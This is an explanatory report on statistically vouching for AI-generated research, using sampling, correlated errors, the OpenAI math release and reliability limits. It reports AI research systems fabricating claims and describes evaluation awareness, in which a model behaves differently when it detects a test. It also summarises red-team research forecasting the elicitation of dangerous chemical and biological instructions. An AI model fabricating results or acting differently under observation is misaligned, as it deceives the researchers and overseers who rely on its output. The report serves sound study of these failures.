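The history of automated research systems doesn't support treating an old system's error rate as a cautious estimate for one built on a better model. Claim-level fabrication was 13.9% for the 2024 system in the table, 50.9% for the 2025 system and 0.4% for the 2026 system. The 2024 system, AI Scientist, started from code templates and fixed datasets. The 2025 system, MLR-Agent, had to do open-ended research without a template, and Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for its higher rate. People also tend to give a more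 capable system more ambitious work, and its error rate on that work may be higher than the old system's rate on easier work.

New instructions can change the error rate even when the model stays the same. In one Kosmos study of solar cells, the scientists warned Kosmos in their instructions that it had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's performance. They told it to use the values in a summary table if its own results differed, unless it could show why. A laboratory that left out this warning could see the same error again. Mitchener and colleagues also found that early runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. The wording of the objective affects the direction of the research, and repeated runs may not reach the same discoveries.

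An AI research system's error rate depends on the problems it is given. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems in May and June 2026. Thirty expert mathematicians refereed the proofs, at least two per proof, without knowing which system had written them. The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three of the four solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar one, but none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. An error rate measured on problems that resemble published work would therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on problems that don't.

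One of the four systems, ProofCouncil, is a program that an academic team built around publicly available models. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the referees accepted its proofs for six of the ten problems with at most minor revisions. They rejected two proofs and asked for major revisions to a third. The program submitted no proof for the tenth problem because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil scored nine out of ten in the third batch, in October 2026.

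ProofCouncil's observed failure rate fell from 40% to 10% between two batches of ten problems, but this doesn't establish that the system improved. The 95% intervals are 17% to 69% and 2% to 40%. If the system's true success rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The second batch also had new problems, and the organisers had replaced the four grades with a numerical score, so nobody can separate the effects of a better system, easier problems and different marking from these two results.

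### Failures that nobody publishes

The October results also include Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. For someone who has to vouch for its submitted proofs, the error rate is two in five. Anyone deciding whether to give Siege the next problem also needs to know that it solved only three in ten, which can't be calculated from the submitted proofs without knowing how many problems it declined.

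Announcements of AI research often omit the number of problems attempted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a rare full account of a test on 68 significant unsolved Erdős problems. Answers had to be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each problem and solved two, or 3%. Four other models solved none.

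Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and the number of problems it solved rose to five. On those five problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. All 172 reported attempts on the remaining problems failed. If Epoch AI had published only the five proofs, readers could not have learned how seldom the model settles major open problems. Epoch AI complains that AI companies, which have produced the most impressive results, disclose little about the experiments behind them. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that claims of AI "accelerating science" often present only the successes and leave out the time people spend checking failures.

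The failed attempts in Epoch AI's test ran out of money or time, and the Lean checker very rarely accepts a wrong proof. Seeing the hidden attempts would therefore do little to help a reader judge whether the five published proofs are correct. Hidden attempts matter much more when the process for selecting results can let wrong ones through.

Suppose a system gets one attempt in ten right, and a selection step keeps 90% of the correct attempts and 5% of the wrong ones. From 1,000 attempts it keeps 90 correct results and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the released results are wrong. If people then move on to harder questions and only one attempt in a hundred is right, the same step keeps 9 correct results and about 50 wrong ones, so about 85% of the released results are wrong. The error rate of the released results has more than doubled, even though the selection step works as well as before.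 A reader who knew how many of the first 1,000 attempts failed could see how much the lower error rate depended on easy questions.

A signer can still judge the first batch. A random sample of its 135 released results will show that roughly a third are wrong, however many attempts the laboratory discarded. The signer does not vouch for the discarded attempts, which affect only what the signer should expect before sampling.

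Choosing the best of many attempts can still make a fixed batch harder to check, because any wrong result that remains has already passed a check by the person or system that selected it. If the signer checks in much the same way, they will tend to miss the same errors. A random sample still represents the batch fairly, but the signer may catch a smaller share of the errors than they would in the same system's unselected work.

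### Tests and ordinary work

Most of these rates come from tests or from work produced for a study. A model can pick up signs that it is being tested and respond differently than it would to an ordinary request, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, each system received the First Proof problems as a file of ten questions to answer in one pass, and few mathematicians ask for help in that form. If a model works more carefully on inputs like this, its test results will understate its error rate in daily use. Adding more test questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

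Sampling finished work avoids this problem. The system writes all the papers before the signer draws the sample, so nothing in the input could have marked which papers would be checked. The sampled papers were therefore written with the same care as the others, apart from chance differences.

The batch has to consist of ordinary work, so a set of papers that a company commissioned as a demonstration would not qualify. If a user's instructions say that experts will check a sample, the model writes every paper in the batch with that warning. A random sample still gives a fair error rate for that batch, but it may underestimate the error rate of later papers written without the warning.

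## What happens to a sample when many results share one error?

If one model writes every paper in a batch, a flaw in the model can cause the same error in many of them. A faulty result can also spread when other papers build on it. In either case, a simple random sample of the finished batch still gives an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

Suppose D papers in a batch of N are faulty and a checker draws n papers at random. Each paper has an n/N chance of entering the sample, so the expected number of faulty papers in the sample is D × n/N. Dividing by n gives an expected sample error rate of D/N, which is the batch's true error rate. This holds even if the faults are related, because expected values still add. The zero-error bound also still applies in that case.

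Related errors make a sample less informative when the checker takes many claims from each of a few papers. They also make predictions about the model's future work less reliable, and a single fault can invalidate several results that depend on it.

### Many claims from a few papers

Checking ten claims in one paper takes less time than checking one claim in each of ten papers, because the checker learns the notation, data and argument only once. But claims in the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth claim adds less information than the first.

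The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly items in the same group resemble each other. Score each claim 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and let p be the share of faulty claims overall. Then ρ is the correlation between the scores of two different claims from the same paper:

ρ = (P(both faulty) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If ρ is 0, claims from one paper are no more alike than claims from different papers. If ρ is 1, every paper is entirely right or entirely wrong. For values in between, finding one faulty claim raises the chance that another claim in the same paper is faulty from p to p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 5% and ρ is 0.5, the chance rises from 5% to 52.5%.

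The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would carry as much information as the related items the checker examined. To derive it, start with the variance of a single score, which is p(1 − p). The total for m claims from one paper has m of these variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Its variance is therefore mp(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the checker takes n claims in all, m from each of n/m randomly drawn papers, the variance of the observed error rate is

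p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent claims the second factor would be 1. The related claims are therefore as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey researchers have long used this correction when interviewers question several households on the same street. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit it to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

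Suppose a checker examines 60 claims, ten from each of six papers, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 60 claims are worth about 11 independent ones. The table gives the effective sample size for other ways of choosing 60 claims.

| Papers drawn | Claims from each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 2 | 55 | 40 | 32 |
| 12 | 5 | 43 | 20 | 13 |
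| 6 | 10 | 32 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

Checking more claims from the same paper soon stops helping. Together they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent claims, which is two when ρ is 0.5. At that ρ, a checker who takes ten claims per paper needs 33 papers, or 330 claims, to match 59 independent claims.

If all 60 claims are sound, treating them as independent gives a zero-error bound of 4.9%. Using the effective sample size of 11 instead gives 24%. That figure is approximate, because the effective sample size matches the precision of an estimate, while the chance of a clean sample depends on how errors are spread among papers. If some papers have no errors and the rest have about 60% of their claims wrong, the exact bound is also about 24%. If each paper's claims are all right or all wrong in half the papers, and errors are independent in the other half, the bound is about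 11%, still more than twice the bound for independent claims.

Nobody seems to have published an intraclass correlation for AI-generated papers, but the fabrication counts from Chen and colleagues suggest that it can be high. They judged 50.9% of the claims in MLR-Agent's 30 papers to be fabricated, yet half of those papers had no fabricated claims. If claims had been fabricated independently at that rate, a paper with only ten claims would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having no fabricated claims. A single invented dataset may invalidate every number computed from it.

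Even a low correlation between errors in the same group matters when the groups are large. The 102 Kosmos statements that scientists checked came from three reports, about 34 from each. If the correlation within reports (ρ) were only 0.05, the 102 statements would give about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the confidence interval around the 20.6% error rate would be about 60% wider.

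A signer who vouches for whole papers can avoid the correction by drawing papers at random and counting a paper as faulty if any of its claims is wrong. Each paper is then a single item, so it doesn't matter how its claims are related. But someone has to check every claim in every sampled paper.

### Many answers to one question

Developers often have a model answer the same question several times and combine the answers, hoping the errors will cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from teams of two to thirty copies of the same model, using 15 openly available models.

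They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They then split each error into parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error that all its answers to one question share, and u is the error that varies from answer to answer. The intraclass correlation is the variance of c divided by the combined variance of c and u. Its median across the models was 0.906. At that value, thirty answers to one question are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers.

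Averaging a team's thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had not shared an error on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked whether the copies of the model also influenced each other. After they subtracted the error common to a question and run, the correlation between copies was close to zero. The model tended to make the same mistake each time it answered the same question.

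Discussion made the answers agree more without making them much more accurate. Five copies of one model answered separately, then saw each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the variance of the shared error fell by only about 1%. Using different models helped a little more. Two answers from different models correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty such answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. This correlation is also a reason for caution when one AI system checks another's work.

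These figures don't transfer directly to research. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and no frontier models. They also switched off extended reasoning and limited the length of the answers. A research system can run code or look up a fact before it answers, which might prevent some shared errors. The correlation varied even among estimation tasks, falling to 0.76 on a set of 15 questions about how many objects a container holds.

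In research, the closest parallel is repeated attempts at one problem. In Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in most of its attempts at five problems and failed in every attempt at the others, which suggests that a frontier model's attempts at a problem also tend to succeed or fail together. Separating the solved problems from the rest after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, and the failed attempts were unfinished rather than false proofs. Still, a signer has little reason to treat five matching answers from one model as five independent confirmations.

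The Fermi study gives weaker evidence that papers on different problems share errors. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, a tendency that could affect a whole batch of research. But it explained a median of only 17% of the variation in error between questions.

### The next batch

Related errors can make a perfect record much less informative about the future. Imagine a batch of 1,000 papers divided into 20 groups of 50. In each group, one paper reports a foundational result and the other 49 depend on it. Each foundational result has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all 50 papers fail. The papers contain no other errors.

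On average, 1% of the papers will be faulty, the same as if each had failed independently. With independent failures, nearly every batch would contain about ten faulty papers, and a batch with 50 would be extremely rare. With the dependent papers, about 82% of batches have no faulty papers and the other 18% have at least 50.

A signer who reads all 1,000 papers in one batch and finds no errors knows that this batch is sound, but the papers amount to only 20 independent trials as evidence about the next batch. The upper bound on the process's error rate is therefore 14%, compared with 0.3% if the papers had been independent.

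Even the 14% holds only for as long as the model, its instructions and its problems stay much the same.

### One sign error and three papers

In OpenAI's mathematical release of 6 October 2026, one error invalidated several papers. The company divided the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results, an average of nearly two per family. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs.

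OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and says most results came from one fixed procedure, using computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. According to the company, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

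Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number at 300 in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). Since 300 is 42% of about 714, the percentage appears to count roughly one main result per manuscript, not one per family. OpenAI acknowledged that the proofs that had not been formalised might contain errors.

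The first three withdrawals came within a day of OpenAI releasing 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. At least one of the three was in algebraic geometry. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation. Lee says some of these revisions were more serious and that the mistakes had invalidated the papers' results.

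Published accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, and Mint also credits the company. A second article by Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says experts detected the error. Both accounts could be true if those experts worked for OpenAI or reported the error to it. Fourteen other manuscripts were revised at the same time, which fits an internal audit somewhat better than a tip from one outside reader but doesn't settle the question.

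What a signer can infer from the three withdrawals about the rest of the release depends on how people found the errors. If OpenAI systematically audited all 722 manuscripts, three might be a rough measure of how many it could not repair. If a few readers found the errors by chance, three is only a minimum. Either way, a signer cannot treat 3/722, or 0.4%, as the error rate without knowing how many manuscripts people checked and how carefully.

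A random sample of 59 manuscripts would probably have missed all three. The chance of drawing none of them is

(663 × 662 × 661) / (722 × 721 × 720) = 0.774

so the sample would have included at least one about 23% of the time. This would not have made the usual conclusion wrong. A clean sample of 59 from this batch supports a claim that fewer than 5% of the manuscripts are faulty, and three faulty manuscripts are well below that limit. If the signer counted all 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts as faulty, the sample would have included at least one about 77% of the time.

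Even drawing one of the three might not have exposed the error, because a checker who drew a dependent paper and accepted the construction it borrowed could have found every new step correct. The chance of drawing the paper where the error began was 59/722, or 8%. A full check of a dependent paper therefore has to include the unproved or recently proved results it relies on.

Sampling whole families would make those connections easier to see and help checkers understand each result better, but they would examine fewer separate lines of work for the same amount of reading. Suppose the three withdrawn papers belonged to one family. A random sample of 59 families, or about 115 manuscripts, would include that family 16% of the time. A random sample of 115 individual manuscripts would include at least one of the three 41% of the time.

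The mathematicians who first looked at the release chose papers for reasons other than estimating an error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his specialty, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. These informed judgments don't support a bound on the error rate of the whole batch.

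Other readers struggled to understand the papers well enough to judge the mathematics. Lee's colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better than before. Under the auditors' rule, a sampled proof counts as faulty if a checker cannot follow it, so poor writing alone could make a random sample of these manuscripts fail.

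Opinion on the release was just as divided. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, welcomed it as the start of "a new era", while the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

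Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread across several manuscripts. According to Infobae, he thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. That would have left the signer with a smaller group of unverified papers to sample, though a Lean proof establishes only its formal statement.

The number of withdrawals may have stayed at three. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), which covers events up to a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, mentions no further withdrawals. The article is mostly about OpenAI's other results, so this omission is weak evidence that the remaining manuscripts are sound. Mathematicians have said that understanding all the material could take months or years.

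### When a shared error is easier to catch

A shared error can also make a checker's work easier if it is widespread. A fault that affects 10% of a large batch will appear at least once in 99.8% of random samples of 59 papers. Once the checker recognises it, others can search the rest of the batch for it. An equal number of unrelated slips would appear in the sample just as often, but finding one would not help anyone find the rest.

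A shared error can also take less work to repair. If many papers rely on the same faulty lemma or script, one correction may fix them all. But if the model repeats the same bad inference across papers, someone has to correct each argument separately.

The advantage also depends on the checker recognising the shared fault. Suppose a fault affects 10% of the papers and a checker has a 50% chance of recognising it. If that chance is independent for each faulty paper, a checker who samples 59 papers has only about a 5% chance of missing the fault altogether. But if the checker would recognise the fault either every time or never, the chance of missing it altogether is about 50%. Sampling more papers barely helps, because a checker who can't recognise the fault will overlook it in every paper.

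Auditors can justify testing an automated control only once because software is consistent. Suppose a company's payment program blocks any invoice that lacks a matching purchase order. If a clerk did this job, an auditor would sample many invoices, because the clerk might apply the rule one day and forget it the next. With the program, the auditor can test one invoice of each relevant kind, confirm that nobody changed the code during the year, and conclude that the program treated the other invoices the same way.

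This shortcut works only if the program treats like cases alike and the auditor can tell which cases are alike. Both are reasonable to assume for the payment program, which applies a written rule to a few known fields. But an AI model may give a different answer when someone rewords a question or asks it again. A checker also can't list in advance which features will make the model handle two proofs the same way.

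The Fermi study suggests why consistency on one question isn't enough. The models made much the same error when they saw a question again, but the size of the error varied greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 powers of ten. Testing a model once on one question would therefore have shown a good deal about its next answer to that question but very little about its answer to a different one.

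The shortcut can still work for parts of AI-generated research that are ordinary programs. If a model writes one data-cleaning script and fifty papers run it unchanged, a checker can test the script on each relevant kind of input and confirm that all fifty used the same version. The checker could then vouch for the data cleaning in all fifty papers, but would still have to examine what each paper concluded from the cleaned data.

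## Can a sample rule out rare but serious errors?

A random sample estimates how often errors occur, but relying on two batches of research with the same error rate can carry very different risks, because some errors do more harm than others. The expected harm from relying on a batch is the chance that each result is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if wrong, added up over all the results.

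Suppose two batches of 1,000 papers each contain ten faulty papers, an error rate of 1%. In the first batch, every fault is trivial, such as a mislabelled axis, and costs $100 in wasted time. In the second, nine faults are just as trivial, but the tenth is a misplaced decimal point in a paper that hospitals use to set the dose of a drug, and it does $10 million of harm. The total cost is $1,000 for the first batch and about $10 million for the second.

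A signer who draws 59 papers at random will probably see no difference between the two batches. A sample from either batch has a 54% chance of containing no faulty paper, and a sample from the second has only a 5.9% chance of including the paper on doses. If the signer does find a fault in the second batch, it will most likely be trivial, which may be falsely reassuring.

The signer could count only serious errors as faults, but would then need a much lower tolerable error rate. If a serious error costs $10 million and the signer accepts an expected cost of $100 per paper, the tolerable rate is one in 100,000. Under the zero-error formula, the signer would have to check about 300,000 papers and find no serious errors to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

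### The limit in software testing

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what a tester can conclude from a long run without failures. They assumed that the failure rate is constant and that the tester starts with no view about it. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is then

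t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years running one copy of the software. Similarly, a signer who starts with no view of how common faults are and reads 59 fault-free papers should expect roughly even odds of at least one fault in the next 59, even if the process stays the same.

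In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

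Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the limit. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing each one improves the software less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

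Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the method that judges each output. They also denied having earlier set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available.

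### When each test is an expert's reading

If each test takes time R and a fraction p of outputs are faulty, the expected testing time before the first failure is R/p. Butler and Finelli showed that a very small p is manageable if R is small enough. For example, a system that receives one input a month in use, but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. But they cautioned that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

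For AI-generated research, judging the answer accounts for nearly all of R. If one paper in 100,000 contains a serious error and a checker reads one paper per working day, the checker would take about 400 years on average to reach the first serious error. Reading 300,000 papers would take about 1,200 years. A thousand checkers could finish in 14 months if they stayed alert through so many sound papers, but developers would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Running more copies of the AI system would not help, because there would still be too few checkers.

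A fixed batch at least limits the work to the number of papers in it. At a paper a day, one person could read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in about three years. But if even one serious error would be unacceptable, reading a sample large enough to give 95% confidence that there are none would save only about 5% of that time.

### What prior evidence can add

Signers usually know something about a system before they draw a sample. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few experts can honestly supply all of those. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the expert can defend. It then uses the full set of probabilities that gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting those beliefs.

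Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed the method for safety systems that act on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on each demand is below y. Before any testing, the most pessimistic reading is that this probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then

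(1 − x)y + x

If y is one in 2,000 and the expert is 99% confident, this comes to 1.05%, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt.

Testing quickly reduces the effect of that doubt, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. After n clean tests, the worst remaining possibility is a failure probability z, low enough for the system to have plausibly passed n tests but high enough to matter. The method finds the z that makes this expression largest:

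[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand when y is one in 2,000, or 0.05%.

| Clean tests | 90% prior confidence | 95% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.069% | 0.054% |
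| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

A tester who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure after 50 clean tests at 1/52, or 1.9%. The expert with 99% prior confidence can claim 0.057%, which is more than 30 times lower. Most of that difference comes from the prior evidence. No number of clean tests will bring the expert's figure below 0.05%, because the expert gave no reason to believe the failure rate was lower than that.

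The exception is an expert who thinks the system may have no faults. If 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence rest on that belief, the worst-case figure after 500 clean tests is 0.004%. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a simple function, a simple design and some formal verification could justify such a belief. They contrast this with a system that the expert knows is too complex to be correct. An AI research system that has already produced wrong results belongs in that group.

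An assessor with weak prior evidence can need a larger sample than the classical calculation suggests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death to claim, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who already has 90% confidence that they are a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, but one with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Similarly, a signer who wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that under 1% of papers are faulty needs 299 clean papers by the classical calculation. By the paper's formula, a signer who already has 90% confidence that the rate is a hundred times lower than that needs 76, and one with 10% confidence needs 517.

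Evidence about one version of a system is weaker evidence about the next. Suppose the first version of the car has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse, the next version must still drive another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than the first version needed. A signer who carries confidence over from one AI model to its successor has the same problem.

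The prior confidence must come from outside the sample, or the signer counts the same clean papers twice. It could come from a record of the same system's earlier results that other people have independently verified. Littlewood and Strigini warned that such records support only modest claims. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and the assessor began with no view, the chance that it will succeed in the eleventh is 11/12, or 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity.

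Expensive safety analyses can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Another approach is to study near misses. If some outputs come close to a serious failure, the pattern among the closest might show how often real failures will happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this on questions designed to make AI models explain how to produce dangerous chemicals and biological agents.

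A model that refuses a harmful question once may answer it on another attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it contains the harmful content. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), took the ten highest scores in a small test set, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rarely questions score that high. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of questions.

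Suppose the worst question in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, where p is the worst question's chance of success per attempt. Extending the line gives a success rate of about once in 460 attempts for the worst question in 10,000, and about once in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

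Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but being off by a factor of ten could change a signer's decision, since a signer might accept a serious error in one paper in 100,000 but not in one in 10,000.

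The method assumes that the later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that the ten highest scores already follow the same pattern as the unseen extremes. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes. They also never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test set, because checking longer forecasts would have cost too much.

Both assumptions are harder to defend for research. The visible errors in a batch might be algebra slips and wrong citations, while the dangerous error is an invented dataset. These errors arise differently, so a trend in the visible ones reveals little about the risk of invented data. A set of papers marked only "sound" also contains no near misses to plot. To find near misses, a signer could have the AI system attempt each problem hundreds of times, but experts would then have to grade every attempt. Jones and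 colleagues did not need expert grading because a computer could calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence or search the responses for a keyword.

More recent methods also need outputs that are easy to grade. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harmful-output probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful output. The method samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare behaviour in stages, keeping the most extreme responses, generating similar prompts, and multiplying the probabilities of the successive stages. This took as few as 200 evaluations, but they were measuring excessive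 length and repetition, which a program can score. They also caution that their probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Leaving errors for later correction

Human research does not meet these standards either. Nobody asks a biologist to prove that fewer than one in 100,000 of her papers contains a dangerous error. Science tolerates mistakes at publication partly because other people may find them later, when they use the result or try to replicate it. A defender of sampling can fairly ask why AI-generated research should have to meet a higher standard. Littlewood and Strigini reached a related conclusion about software. They found that engineers who achieved extremely high reliability would not know it until the software had been used a great deal.

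Later correction is a good defence when using a result exposes the error before it does much harm. If a lemma in pure mathematics is false, people who build on it may run into a contradiction, and the main harm is their wasted time. Somebody must also trace the contradiction back to the lemma and tell its other users. This may not happen in mathematics, where, according to Castillo-Ramirez, journals rarely publish corrections.

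The defence is much weaker when people act quickly. Suppose an undiscovered error has the same chance of being found each month, and finding it takes two years on average. Someone who waits five years before relying on the result has a 92% chance of hearing about the error first, but someone who acts after a month has only a 4% chance. If AI systems produce ten times as many papers for the same number of readers, and the average delay grows to 20 years, someone who waits five years has only a 22% chance.

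An error in a drug dose or a bridge's safety limit may cause harm the first time the result is used. Human research of this kind normally goes through further testing between publication and practice. For example, regulators require clinical trials before they approve a drug. An AI-generated result that skips such a stage therefore gets less protection than a human one.

A second safeguard can also reduce how reliable a result needs to be. Bishop and colleagues describe how the operators of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally needed its protection software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler protection system built in hardware. Similarly, a hospital could first try a new dose from a paper on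 a few closely monitored patients. As long as the staff had not taken their warning thresholds from the same paper, an error in it would harm many people only if the monitoring also failed.

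## Do AI systems make the mistakes that reviewers know how to find?

Few reviewers give every line of a paper the same attention. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. Experts look hardest where people usually make mistakes, and they treat clumsy writing or a missing citation as a sign of deeper problems. They learned these habits from human authors, so the habits work on AI-generated research only if AI systems make mistakes in the same places and good writing still indicates sound research.

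### What selective reading relies on

Suppose human authors make 80% of their errors in one half of each paper, and a checker closely reads only that half. If the checker recognises every error there, they find 80% of the total. If an AI system's errors are spread evenly through its papers, the checker finds only 50% by reading the same half. They wouldn't notice the drop, because the errors they missed are in passages they didn't read.

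Surface cues such as bad writing save time in a similar way. Suppose 10% of a batch is seriously faulty, and 60% of the faulty papers are badly written, compared with 15% of the sound ones. About 31% of the badly written papers will then be faulty, but only 5% of the well-written ones, so a checker with little time should start with the badly written papers. If a program rewrites every paper in the same smooth prose without fixing the faults, the checker loses this cue, and about 10% of whichever papers they pick will be faulty.

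In AI-assisted manuscripts, complex writing may even be a sign of weaker research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with higher scientific merit, as judged by peers, in manuscripts written without AI help, but with lower merit in manuscripts written with it. Promotional language showed the same pattern. The paper warns that editors may now rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Those can't help a signer choose among papers that all came from one AI system.

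### Placement, clustering and confidence

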